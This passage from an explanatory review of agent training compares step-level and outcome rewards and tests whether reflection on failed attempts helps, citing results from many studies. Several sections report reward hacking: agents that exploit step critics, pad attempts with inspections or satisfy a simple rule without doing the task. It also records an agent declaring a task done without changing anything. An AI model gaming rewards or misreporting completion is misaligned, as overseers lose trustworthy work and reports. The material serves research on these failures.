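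The critic for the search questions was DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the agent, but on ALFWorld the agent acted as its own critic. Each supervised attempt uses 1.8 to 2.5 times the resources of an ordinary one. The environment must also let the program undo a step; otherwise, the critic has to judge the action before seeing its result.

When Gao and colleagues replaced about twice as many steps during training, the average on the search questions fell to 31.1%, below DAPO. The better the original action was, the less a rewrite improved it, and rewriting an already good action could confuse the agent.

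## Do step scores train better agents than the final outcome alone?

Most of the methods above beat GRPO in their own experiments, but DeepSeek trained one of the best-known reasoning models without a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes rule-based rewards. A program checked the final answer to each problem or ran submitted code against tests, and a second reward of equal weight scored the format of the response. With these rewards alone, a preliminary model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

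DeepSeek had observed that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them to counter this would have taken more compute and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists two further reasons DeepSeek dropped process reward models. General reasoning has no obvious unit to call a step, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also abandoned a search method because the model that estimated the value of unfinished solutions was too hard to train. Of these objections, only the lack of an obvious unit does not apply to agents, whose steps end when the environment responds.

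DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. But it used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates in the last stage of training, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### Editing film trailers with and without step scores

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared rewards for whole attempts, for steps and for tokens on the same tasks. In this study from October 2026, an agent edits film trailers, using a command line and eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound. It may take up to 100 steps. The 797 tasks come from 49 films and their released trailers, and fall into four types that follow the order of an editor's work:

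| Task type | What the agent does | Steps, untrained | Basis of the outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the right shots from a larger set | 22 | Overlap with the real trailer |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | 15 | Agreement with the real order |
| Rough Cut | Sets where each shot starts and ends | 22 | 40% cut points, 60% a model's judgement |
| Fine Cut | Arranges dialogue, music and transitions | 87 | A model's judgement |

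Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the finished edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores the steps, reading ten at a time. The step judge gives +1 for useful new information, a verified correction or an edit that advances the task, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or needless repetition, or it can abstain. Each step score is the average of three judgements. Because the judges are separate models, an agent can't raise both rewards by exploiting a quirk of only one, although two Gemini models may well share some quirks.

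Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates with each method. For the step scores, they used the formula from the previous section with its weight λ. One run kept λ at 0.5. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30:

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \quad \text{for } 20 < u < 30$$

The weight falls quickly at first, from 0.36 at update 21 to 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 on, the agent learns from outcomes alone.

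The table shows average scores on 81 tasks from six other films, with four attempts at each task. The overall score weights each task type by its number of tasks.

| Training | Selection | Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Step scores, fixed λ | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
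| Step scores, decaying λ | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

Decaying step scores gave the best overall result, with almost nine tenths of the gain over outcomes alone coming from the Fine Cut task. On the shorter tasks, the two methods performed about equally. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attempts at Fine Cut mix good and bad steps more than attempts at the other tasks, which makes a single reward for the whole attempt less informative. When the step judge rated the untrained agent's work, it marked 17% of Fine Cut steps as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% in Content Selection.

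### How a fixed weight led to unfinished edits

With a fixed weight, the agent learned to collect evidence but often delivered no edit. The table shows averages per attempt on the same 81 tasks.

| Training | Steps | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed λ | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, decaying λ | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

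After update 30, the step scores in the fixed-weight run kept rising while the outcome scores fell. In Content Selection, the agent's final score was 0.482, hardly better than the 0.478 it would have earned by submitting every shot.

Each step got credit only for its own score, compared with the scores of the same step number in other attempts, so this problem differs from the one in which long attempts add up more points. Looking at one more image can be a reasonable step every time and still leave too few steps to finish the job. The judge could do little to stop this, because the rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command with the same result in three consecutive steps. Slightly different inspections would not have triggered it.

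The extra steps hurt performance most on tasks that had been short. The fixed-weight agent took 85 steps to put shuffled shots in order, while the agent trained on outcomes took 32. The fixed-weight agent also took 85 steps on Fine Cut, but the untrained agent had already needed 87, which may be why the fixed weight still helped there.

The two runs with step scores share their first 20 updates, so the comparison between fixed and decaying weights is fairly well controlled. But Zhao and colleagues chose the decay interval after seeing the curves of the fixed-weight run. A developer with a new task would have to notice when step scores and outcomes begin to diverge.

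### Why feedback on every token failed

Self-distillation gives the most detailed feedback. The agent learns to match, token by token, the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that has extra information. That information was the reference answer in one version and a suggestion for the next action, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the other.

The reference answers hardly changed the copy's predictions, so the agent had little to learn from them. About 5% of the steps, containing 18% of the tokens, accounted for 47% of the total difference between the copy and the agent. Because training averaged over all tokens, the many steps without a useful difference may have diluted the effect of these few.

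The suggestions changed the predictions about 15 times as much, and the agent got worse. Its written reasoning fell from 644 characters per step to 59, its attempts shortened from 42 steps to 12, and in 35% of attempts it never looked at an image. A model with the next action in its prompt plausibly has little need to reason, so the agent may have learned to skip reasoning even though it had no such suggestion itself. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the cause. They found almost no correlation between how much the copy disagreed with an attempt and how well the attempt scored.

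The comparison disadvantages self-distillation, which learned from one attempt per task in each update, while the GRPO runs learned from eight. More attempts might have helped the version with reference answers. They seem less likely to have fixed the version with suggestions, whose average training score fell from 0.166 to 0.020.

### What outcome training improves

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested agents under different step limits. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and with two methods that credit parts of an attempt separately, GiGPO and PPO. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and the full limit is 70 steps. For BFCL, the function-calling benchmark,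 the full limit is 24 steps.

| Training | FrozenLake, quarter limit | FrozenLake, full limit | BFCL, quarter limit | BFCL, full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 61.6% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 72.4% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| PPO | 38.5% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 33.4% |
| GRPO, varied limits | 37.6% | 73.5% | 8.5% | 30.8% |

The agent trained with GRPO clearly beat the untrained one when both had plenty of steps, but did slightly worse when they had a quarter as many. The 8-billion-parameter model had a larger drop on DeepCoder-MT, a set of programming problems in which the agent sees test results after each submission. With a quarter of the steps, GRPO training lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 31.5%.

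FrozenLake is small enough for a program to calculate the exact value of every action, assuming the best play in the remaining steps. When Zhu and colleagues used these values as step rewards, the agent kept its advantage under tight limits. GiGPO also helped, because positions on a grid recur often. This benefit was less consistent with the larger model, where GiGPO reached 71.5% at the full limit, below GRPO's 78.0%.

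On BFCL, where nobody can calculate exact values, GiGPO and PPO performed much like GRPO, although PPO was two to three percentage points ahead at every limit with both models. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out, and concluded that even this strong judge could not reliably supply good step scores for tasks like BFCL.

To see what training had changed, they placed the trained and untrained models in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT. After an inserted mistake, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. When both models continued from such a mistake on FrozenLake, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the untrained model 38.6%. On BFCL, the trained model corrected a failed function call in its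 next step 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% before training. So outcome training mainly taught the agent to recover from errors.

A probable reason is that the outcome reward is the same whether the agent reaches a solution in two steps or ten. On DeepCoder-MT, the agent can submit a rough draft, read the error messages and fix it. The study scores each step there by the share of tests its program passes, so a draft written to get error messages gets a low score even when it leads to a solution. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from a sensible strategy for an agent with steps to spare.

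The last row of the table supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues kept the outcome reward but drew a different step limit for each group of attempts, from a tenth of the full limit up to the full limit, and told the agent what the limit was. Across all tasks, models and training methods, success rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full limit and by about one point at the full limit. On BFCL at a quarter of the limit, this change raised success more than GiGPO or PPO did, without using step scores.

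### A model that grades its own steps

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique after every step of a mathematical solution, along with a verdict of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). The critic learned from outcomes, since its reward depended on whether its last verdict correctly judged the final answer. In an additional experiment, they used the verdicts as step rewards for the reasoning.

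The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (Pass@1) rose from 48.4% to 49.6%. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They did not consider this a robust gain, and the individual results support their caution:

| Test set | Problems | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 27.9 → 30.4 | 56.7 → 53.3 |
| AMC23 | 83 | 60.5 → 64.2 | 81.9 → 83.1 |
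| MATH-500 | 500 | 82.9 → 82.6 | 92.6 → 92.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 27.9 → 27.3 | 49.3 → 48.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 42.7 → 43.6 | 57.3 → 59.0 |

The entire gain in Pass@1 comes from the two smallest sets, AIME24 and AMC23, since the changes on the other three cancel out. Xu and colleagues also evaluated the model without step rewards 16 times on these two sets. Its Pass@1 on AIME24 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so a difference of 2.5 points between two single evaluations is well within the noise. On AMC23, its average was 62.3, and using that average as the baseline reduces the gain from 3.7 to 1.9 points.

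The critic accepted 85.1% of the correct steps but caught only 57.3% of the wrong ones, as labeled by GPT-5-mini. Its F1 score was 67.4%.

How the scores entered the update may have mattered as much. Each step received the sum of the normalized scores of the steps after it, and a solution had around 250 very short steps. If 200 later steps each scored 0.1 standard deviations above the average, their sum would be 20. At the experiment's weight of 0.5, this would add 10 to an outcome advantage that is usually around 1. Cheng and colleagues had seen training collapse with summed step scores. Xu and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence against other ways of using the same critic.

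### Step scores from a ready-made decision model

The largest gains come from a critic without task-specific training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Given the task and the log of the attempt, it estimates the probability that each step made progress. Under its instructions for ALFWorld, searching a new place counts as progress but repeating an earlier step does not.

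They added the normalized probabilities to the advantages of three training methods. GraphGPO extends GiGPO's comparison of recurring states to a graph of all the states visited. The agent was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each arrow goes from success without the step scores to success with them.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
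| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

The gains are much smaller where the method already assigned credit to individual steps. In ALFWorld, the agent trained with the new scores searched new places, while agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO more often returned to places they had already visited. In WebShop, it chose the wrong product about half as often as the agent trained with GRPO.

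The critic can see from the log whether the attempt succeeded, which it could not do during a live task, so it could simply give high scores to everything in a successful attempt. In ALFWorld, however, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions without effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts.

On WebShop, the scores can mislead even when each one is reasonable. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46. Comparing every step with all the others therefore taught the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. The decision model needed no training, but they chose this comparison and a smaller weight for WebShop after short pilot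 runs, and they also rewrote the question.

### Why do the results disagree?

Differences in critic quality explain much of the variation in results. In one run, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave 1 to every valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to satisfy the rule by looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 updates, it solved 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. All three runs used the same training games, and the two with step scores gave them the same weight. The TRIAGE experiments also suggest that critic quality matters, since the labelling model without reasoning made results worse. Comparing FrozenLake with BFCL is less useful for testing critic quality because the tasks differ too.

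A good critic does not guarantee a better agent. In WebShop, similar scores helped or hurt depending on the comparison, and in video editing, the same judge helped with one weight schedule and hurt with another. A judge can also score most steps correctly at the start of training but become less useful once the agent has learned to produce the steps it scores highly.

Task length is a weaker explanation. It fits the video study, but Fine Cut is the only long task type there, and it also differs in subject and scoring. The audio tools return text, so the agent has to arrange music and dialogue it cannot hear. Length also does not predict the results across studies. Step scores helped in WebShop, where attempts have at most 15 steps, but the available signals did little on BFCL, where they have up to 24.

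Training duration matters when the agent can exploit the scores. The simple rule for ALFWorld helped at update 10 and hurt later, as did the fixed weight in video editing. Choudhury's agent also eventually exploited its learned critic. But long training alone does not cause the failure. Fan and colleagues trained on ALFWorld for 150 updates with a fixed weight of 1, three times as long as the video study and with twice the weight, and attempts became shorter instead of longer. One likely reason is that the decision model's instructions penalized repeated steps and pointless returns much more broadly than the video judge's rule did.

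Training length also affects whether a comparison is fair. With step scores, the ALFWorld agent reached 80% success on the trainer's own tests after 70 updates. It needed 120 updates with GiGPO and had not reached 80% after 150 with GRPO. Some of the advantage of step scores at the end of such a run may therefore come from faster learning, and a longer GRPO run would match that part. The video study used 6,400 attempts per GRPO run and Fan and colleagues used 19,200, while DeepSeek's preliminary model learned from about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek's warning about large-scale training can therefore be correct even though step scores helped in these small experiments.

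Unequal compute cannot explain the ALFWorld result. Training with the decision model took 35% to 37% fewer environment steps than GRPO on the same games, because attempts ended sooner. It also took less time (59.9 hours against 69.9 in one of the three pairs of runs), and the calls to the decision model cost under $20 per run. In video editing, the better agent, trained with decaying step scores, made 99.5 tool calls per attempt, nearly twice as many as the agent trained on outcomes. Its lead might shrink under a tighter step limit, given the findings of Zhu and colleagues, but the video study did not test this.

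Random variation could plausibly explain the smaller differences. Zhao and colleagues trained each video agent only once, and Fine Cut has only 26 test tasks. Their repeated evaluations reduce noise in the scores but don't account for variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues also trained each method once. The ALFWorld gain over GRPO is more reliable because it appeared in all three pairs of runs, but plain GRPO had only two runs on WebShop, and each variant in the ALFWorld ablations had only one.

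The size of that gain probably depends on the agent. In the PROVER experiments, a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 93.8% on ALFWorld with plain GRPO. That leaves room for at most 6.2 more points, far less than the 24-point improvement that Fan and colleagues measured with their smaller model.

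## Does reflecting on a failed attempt help the next one?

Unlike step scores, which change an agent through training, a reflection can help without changing the agent's weights, because the agent reads it before retrying the task. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works better than retrying without a reflection. Reflection helps most when something outside the model checks the attempt and the feedback identifies what went wrong. Over the same number of attempts, its advantage over plain retries is often small and depends on the model.

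### How Reflexion retries a task

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the best-known version:

1. A language model, the actor, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, it compares the answer with the correct one, applies a simple rule, asks a language model or runs tests.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier reflections. It writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
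4. The program stores this text in a memory that holds only the last one to three reflections, so the prompt stays short.
5. The environment resets, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt. This continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1 but overlooked the lamp beside it, went to another desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first. It also recorded where the lamp was: "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1, find the lamp". On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and then turned on the lamp. Since the same order worked this time, the useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location.

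A pass-or-fail signal could not have supplied that location. It carries at most one bit, while the trajectory contains everything the environment returned. A reflection picks out a small part of this and puts it where the agent will read it. If *x* is the task and $m_1$ the first reflection, the two attempts are samples from

$$\tau_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \tau_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m_1)$$

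The weights θ are the same in both attempts, and only the text the model reads has changed. The effect ends when the program deletes the memory, unless a developer also uses the reflections for training.

### What Reflexion gained

On ALFWorld, the evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted under the same rule without reflecting. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the gain was 20 points.

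On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion had GPT-4 write its own tests and reflect when its program failed them. The success rate rose from 80.1% with GPT-4 alone to 91.0%. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since GPT-4 alone wrote only one program per problem and Reflexion could write several.

The quality of the tests mattered a great deal. On MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's success rate from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent stopped revising once a program passed the tests it had written itself, but 16.3% of the programs that passed on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

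Shinn and colleagues separated the tests from the reflections on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One program, no tests or reflection | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Both | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not identify which programs were already correct, and it broke some of them. Tests alone exposed errors, but the model did not fix them. Each eight-point difference is four problems, so the evidence is only suggestive. The benefit also depended on the model. StarChat-beta, a small open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

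### Correct answers as a stop signal

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that some reported gains came from information a real user would not have. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, up to twice. In one version, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had to decide without that check whether to change its answer.

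| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, with correct answers | Two rounds, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

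If the program stops as soon as the model answers correctly, the model can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. This alone can produce large gains on multiple-choice questions. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the untried options would raise the score from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, which is almost as much as it actually rose.

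Without the correct answers, every score fell. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

Huang and colleagues also compared debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's solutions, with a majority vote among independent answers. When both methods used nine answers in total, debate reached 83.0% on the school mathematics problems and voting reached 88.2%. They did not compare the self-correction prompt with voting, but that prompt already did worse than a single answer.

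Some other gains came from an incomplete first instruction. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised a model's coverage of the 20 to 30 concepts it was meant to include in a text from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added this request, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

Of the Reflexion results, the objection applies most directly to HotPotQA, where the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. On ALFWorld, the environment signaled when a task was complete. On HumanEval, the feedback came from running tests, although the model had written them.

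### Reviewing an answer without new information

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared models with people. Both answered questions, then saw their own answers again and were asked whether they agreed or disagreed, with no further information. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise. The tasks were four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, questions about the order of events, and guessing a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The table shows results for the people and three of the five models. For ratings, it gives mean squared error, so lower is better.

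| | Mathematics | Order of events | Ratings (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% | 2.43 → 2.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% | 1.79 → 1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% | 1.76 → 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.06 |

People improved on all three tasks, while all five models got worse at guessing ratings. Some of that decline came from the prompt, which may have encouraged disagreement. The decline shrank but did not disappear when the prompt told the model to revise only if it found a specific error.

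To check whether reviewing differs from answering afresh, Tao and colleagues repeated both procedures ten times. On the mathematics questions, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse when it reviewed. On the questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 did significantly better when it reviewed, scoring 54.8% compared with 53.0% when it answered afresh. This contradicts Tao and colleagues' statement that reviewing never produced a significant improvement.

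They explain the general failure with an argument from information theory. Let *X* be the question, *Y* the right answer and $\hat{Y}_1$ the model's first answer. The model produced $\hat{Y}_1$ from the question and random sampling alone, so

$$I(Y; \hat{Y}_1 \mid X) = 0$$

A model that rereads its own answer gains no information about the right answer beyond what the question contained. This does not explain the whole result, because the people also received no new information and still improved, perhaps by catching careless slips. In mathematics, the answer already follows from the question, so a model that fails needs a better calculation, not more information, and a second look can sometimes produce one.

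Knowing that an answer is wrong is often not enough to fix it. In a further experiment, models were told whether their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions were wrong. Randomly guessing among the other three options would correct 33.3% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 corrected 37.2%, but GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 each corrected about 17%. The weaker models benefited mainly because they also learned which answers to keep.

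The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and January 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 on the mathematics questions, and both lost about a point or less when they reviewed their answers. Newer models give mixed results. In *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement at turning points in research projects, five recent models repaired 422 errors and introduced 302 in a first review, then repaired 264 and introduced 305 in a second. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review and fell to 42.3% after the second. The models could read more of the project files during each review, which may explain some of the first gain.

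*SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models notice when errors in a simulation matter, found that two models with the same version number differed widely in how much they gained from reviewing their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 correct ones to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong. Recent models can thus improve their answers by reviewing them, but a developer has to test this for each model and task.

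### Feedback that names the defect

Agents are in a better position than a model rereading its own answer, because they can get feedback on what failed from the environment or a judge. In October 2026, *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues) compared reflection with fresh retries, using twelve GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The models wrote programs for 81 optimization problems, such as cutting the pieces customers order from as few lengths of stock as possible. Each program had to finish within a minute, produce a valid solution within 1% of the optimum and use a prescribed method, which GPT-6 Astra checked by reading the code.

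Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. Each failure led to two separate series of retries. In one, the model started again from the original task. In the other, the model read its program, the program's output and the judge's explanation, then wrote advice. The next call received the old program and the advice.

| | Solved after one retry | Solved after up to nine retries |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 67 of 119 | 110 of 119 |
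| Reflection | 94 of 119 | 117 of 119 |

Reflection helped most when the judge had rejected the method, because the judge's explanation identified the fault. After these rejections, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases with reflection, while fresh attempts succeeded in 38 of 101. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 101 cases count a model again each time it repeats the same mistake on the same problem. When the solution was valid but not good enough, the only feedback was that it missed the target, and reflection fixed 25 of 64 cases.

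In one cutting problem, Claude Sonnet 5 found a plan that used 87 lengths of stock, the true optimum, and labelled it "optimal". The judge rejected the program because it had shown only that no better plan existed among the cutting patterns it had generated. In its reflection, the model identified the line that set the label and recommended "feasible" unless the program could prove that no other patterns would do better. The revised program again returned a plan using 87 lengths but included the missing check, and the judge accepted it. Without reflection, the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts, although the task instructions stated the rule.

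Unproven claims of optimality account for much of the overall result. After one retry, the models had solved 27 more problems with reflection than without it, but this lead would have been 8 if the judge had accepted such claims. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 claims and contributed 17 of the 27 extra problems. The other models solved 68 of the 84 problems they had first failed with reflection, and 58 without it. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each solved one problem fewer with reflection.

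The experiment also doesn't show how much the written advice contributed, because reflection retries received the old program as well. A model can often repair an almost correct program more easily than write a new one. A fairer comparison would give both groups the program and the judge's explanation, but give only one group the advice.

### Is the written lesson better than the record?

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, made a similar comparison on 75 bugs in real Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini failed in 181 attempts, and the agent retried each failure in five ways, always from the original code:

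| What the retry received | Fixed, of 181 |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 54 |
| A shortened record of the failed attempt | 71 |
| A lesson that the model wrote from this record | 67 |
| A program's summary of the failing tests and error messages | 64 |
| The lesson and the summary | 72 |

All four kinds of memory did better than a plain retry, by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lesson did slightly worse than the record it summarized, although it required an extra model call. It could be anywhere from about five points better than the record to nine points worse. With the larger GPT-5.4, the lesson was 3.5 points behind the record.

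This differs from Reflexion's own test on HotPotQA, where adding a reflection scored 8 points higher than showing the model only its last attempt. Newer models may be better at finding what they need in a long record, which could explain the difference, but the tasks also differ, and Reflexion's test had only 100 questions. Neither experiment used a model trained specifically to write reflections.

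Part of the benefit may come from making the agent do more work. In one case, the failed attempt had declared the task done without changing a file, and fewer retries ended this way with memory. A bare notice that the last attempt had failed had no clear effect. In a later run on 156 of the failures with GPT-5.4 mini, the record fixed 12.2 percentage points more than the notice, but the difference was not significant with GPT-5.4.

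The main results count a bug as fixed if the tests that reveal it pass. When Ye and colleagues ran the full test suites, retries that had seen earlier test results more often broke something else, which reduced their advantage. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, a failing test can show a symptom without identifying its cause. An agent that follows the test results closely may therefore fix only the symptom.

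### Giving plain retries the same number of attempts

Simply retrying is a strong alternative to reflection because a model's second attempt can differ from its first even with the same prompt. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), GPT-4 with simple retries solved 92.0% of HumanEval problems for $2.51. An agent that combined Reflexion with a debugger cost $7.26 and solved 92.9%, an accuracy difference within the margin of error.

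*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion with plain retry, giving each up to six attempts and the same first attempt. Both stopped as soon as the environment reported success, so the external check helped them equally. The table shows the share of tasks each solved in MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks, and in WebShop.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
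|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better with two models and worse with the third, on both benchmarks. The 16-point gain on WebShop is too large to be due to chance, and it is surprising because Shinn and colleagues had stopped their own WebShop test after four rounds without improvement.

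Bai and colleagues also reran the original ALFWorld and HotPotQA tests with GPT-4o mini. On HotPotQA, plain retries raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 50% in five attempts, and Reflexion reached 49%. In the original 2023 test, the agent without reflections never solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first. Much of Reflexion's original 20-point gain may therefore have come from comparing it with a baseline that kept giving the same answers. On ALFWorld, Reflexion finished at 76.1% and plain retry at 74.6%, a gap of 1.5 points compared with 22 in the original test.

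Despite these similar totals, Reflexion solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that plain retry missed, and plain retry solved 13 that Reflexion missed. A reflection can help the agent fix its mistake, but a wrong diagnosis can mislead it on every remaining attempt. When Bai and colleagues hid the reflections from the agent in a random quarter of its retries, success on ALFWorld rose to 81.3%, although this was the best of several settings they tried.

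Vague feedback seems to help little more than simply trying again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared three ways of using three attempts: starting afresh, reflecting on the last answer, and following general advice to check assumptions and evidence. Neither reflection nor the advice did better than starting afresh.

Even a specific diagnosis helps only if the model acts on it. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on writing new trick questions without copying known ones. The models explained why their rejected questions had failed and then tried again. When the new question also failed, it failed for the same kind of reason 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Two of the three kinds of reflection did about as well as plain retries, and the third, written explanations, did slightly better.

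Small models can have particular trouble using feedback. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models did better when they started over than when they tried to repair a failed program, and that feedback from running the program made the smallest models worse.

To avoid committing every retry to one diagnosis, Bai and colleagues' method VEX² has a model list several possible strategies after each failure and divide the remaining attempts among them. In one shopping task, the agent chose the requested colour of foundation but bought the wrong product. The model planned three attempts with a different product and two to recheck the first product's options. The next attempt succeeded. VEX² beat plain retry in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop, though the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due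 to chance.

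## How can reflection become a training signal?

An agent that relies on reflection has to fail before it gets a reflection to learn from. Training can move the benefit into the agent's weights, so it does better on the first attempt at a new task. Developers can reward a reflection when the retry that follows it succeeds, or train the agent to reproduce the improved retry without seeing the reflection. They can also use the feedback to compute a training target for every token of the failed attempt.

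### Rewarding the reflection

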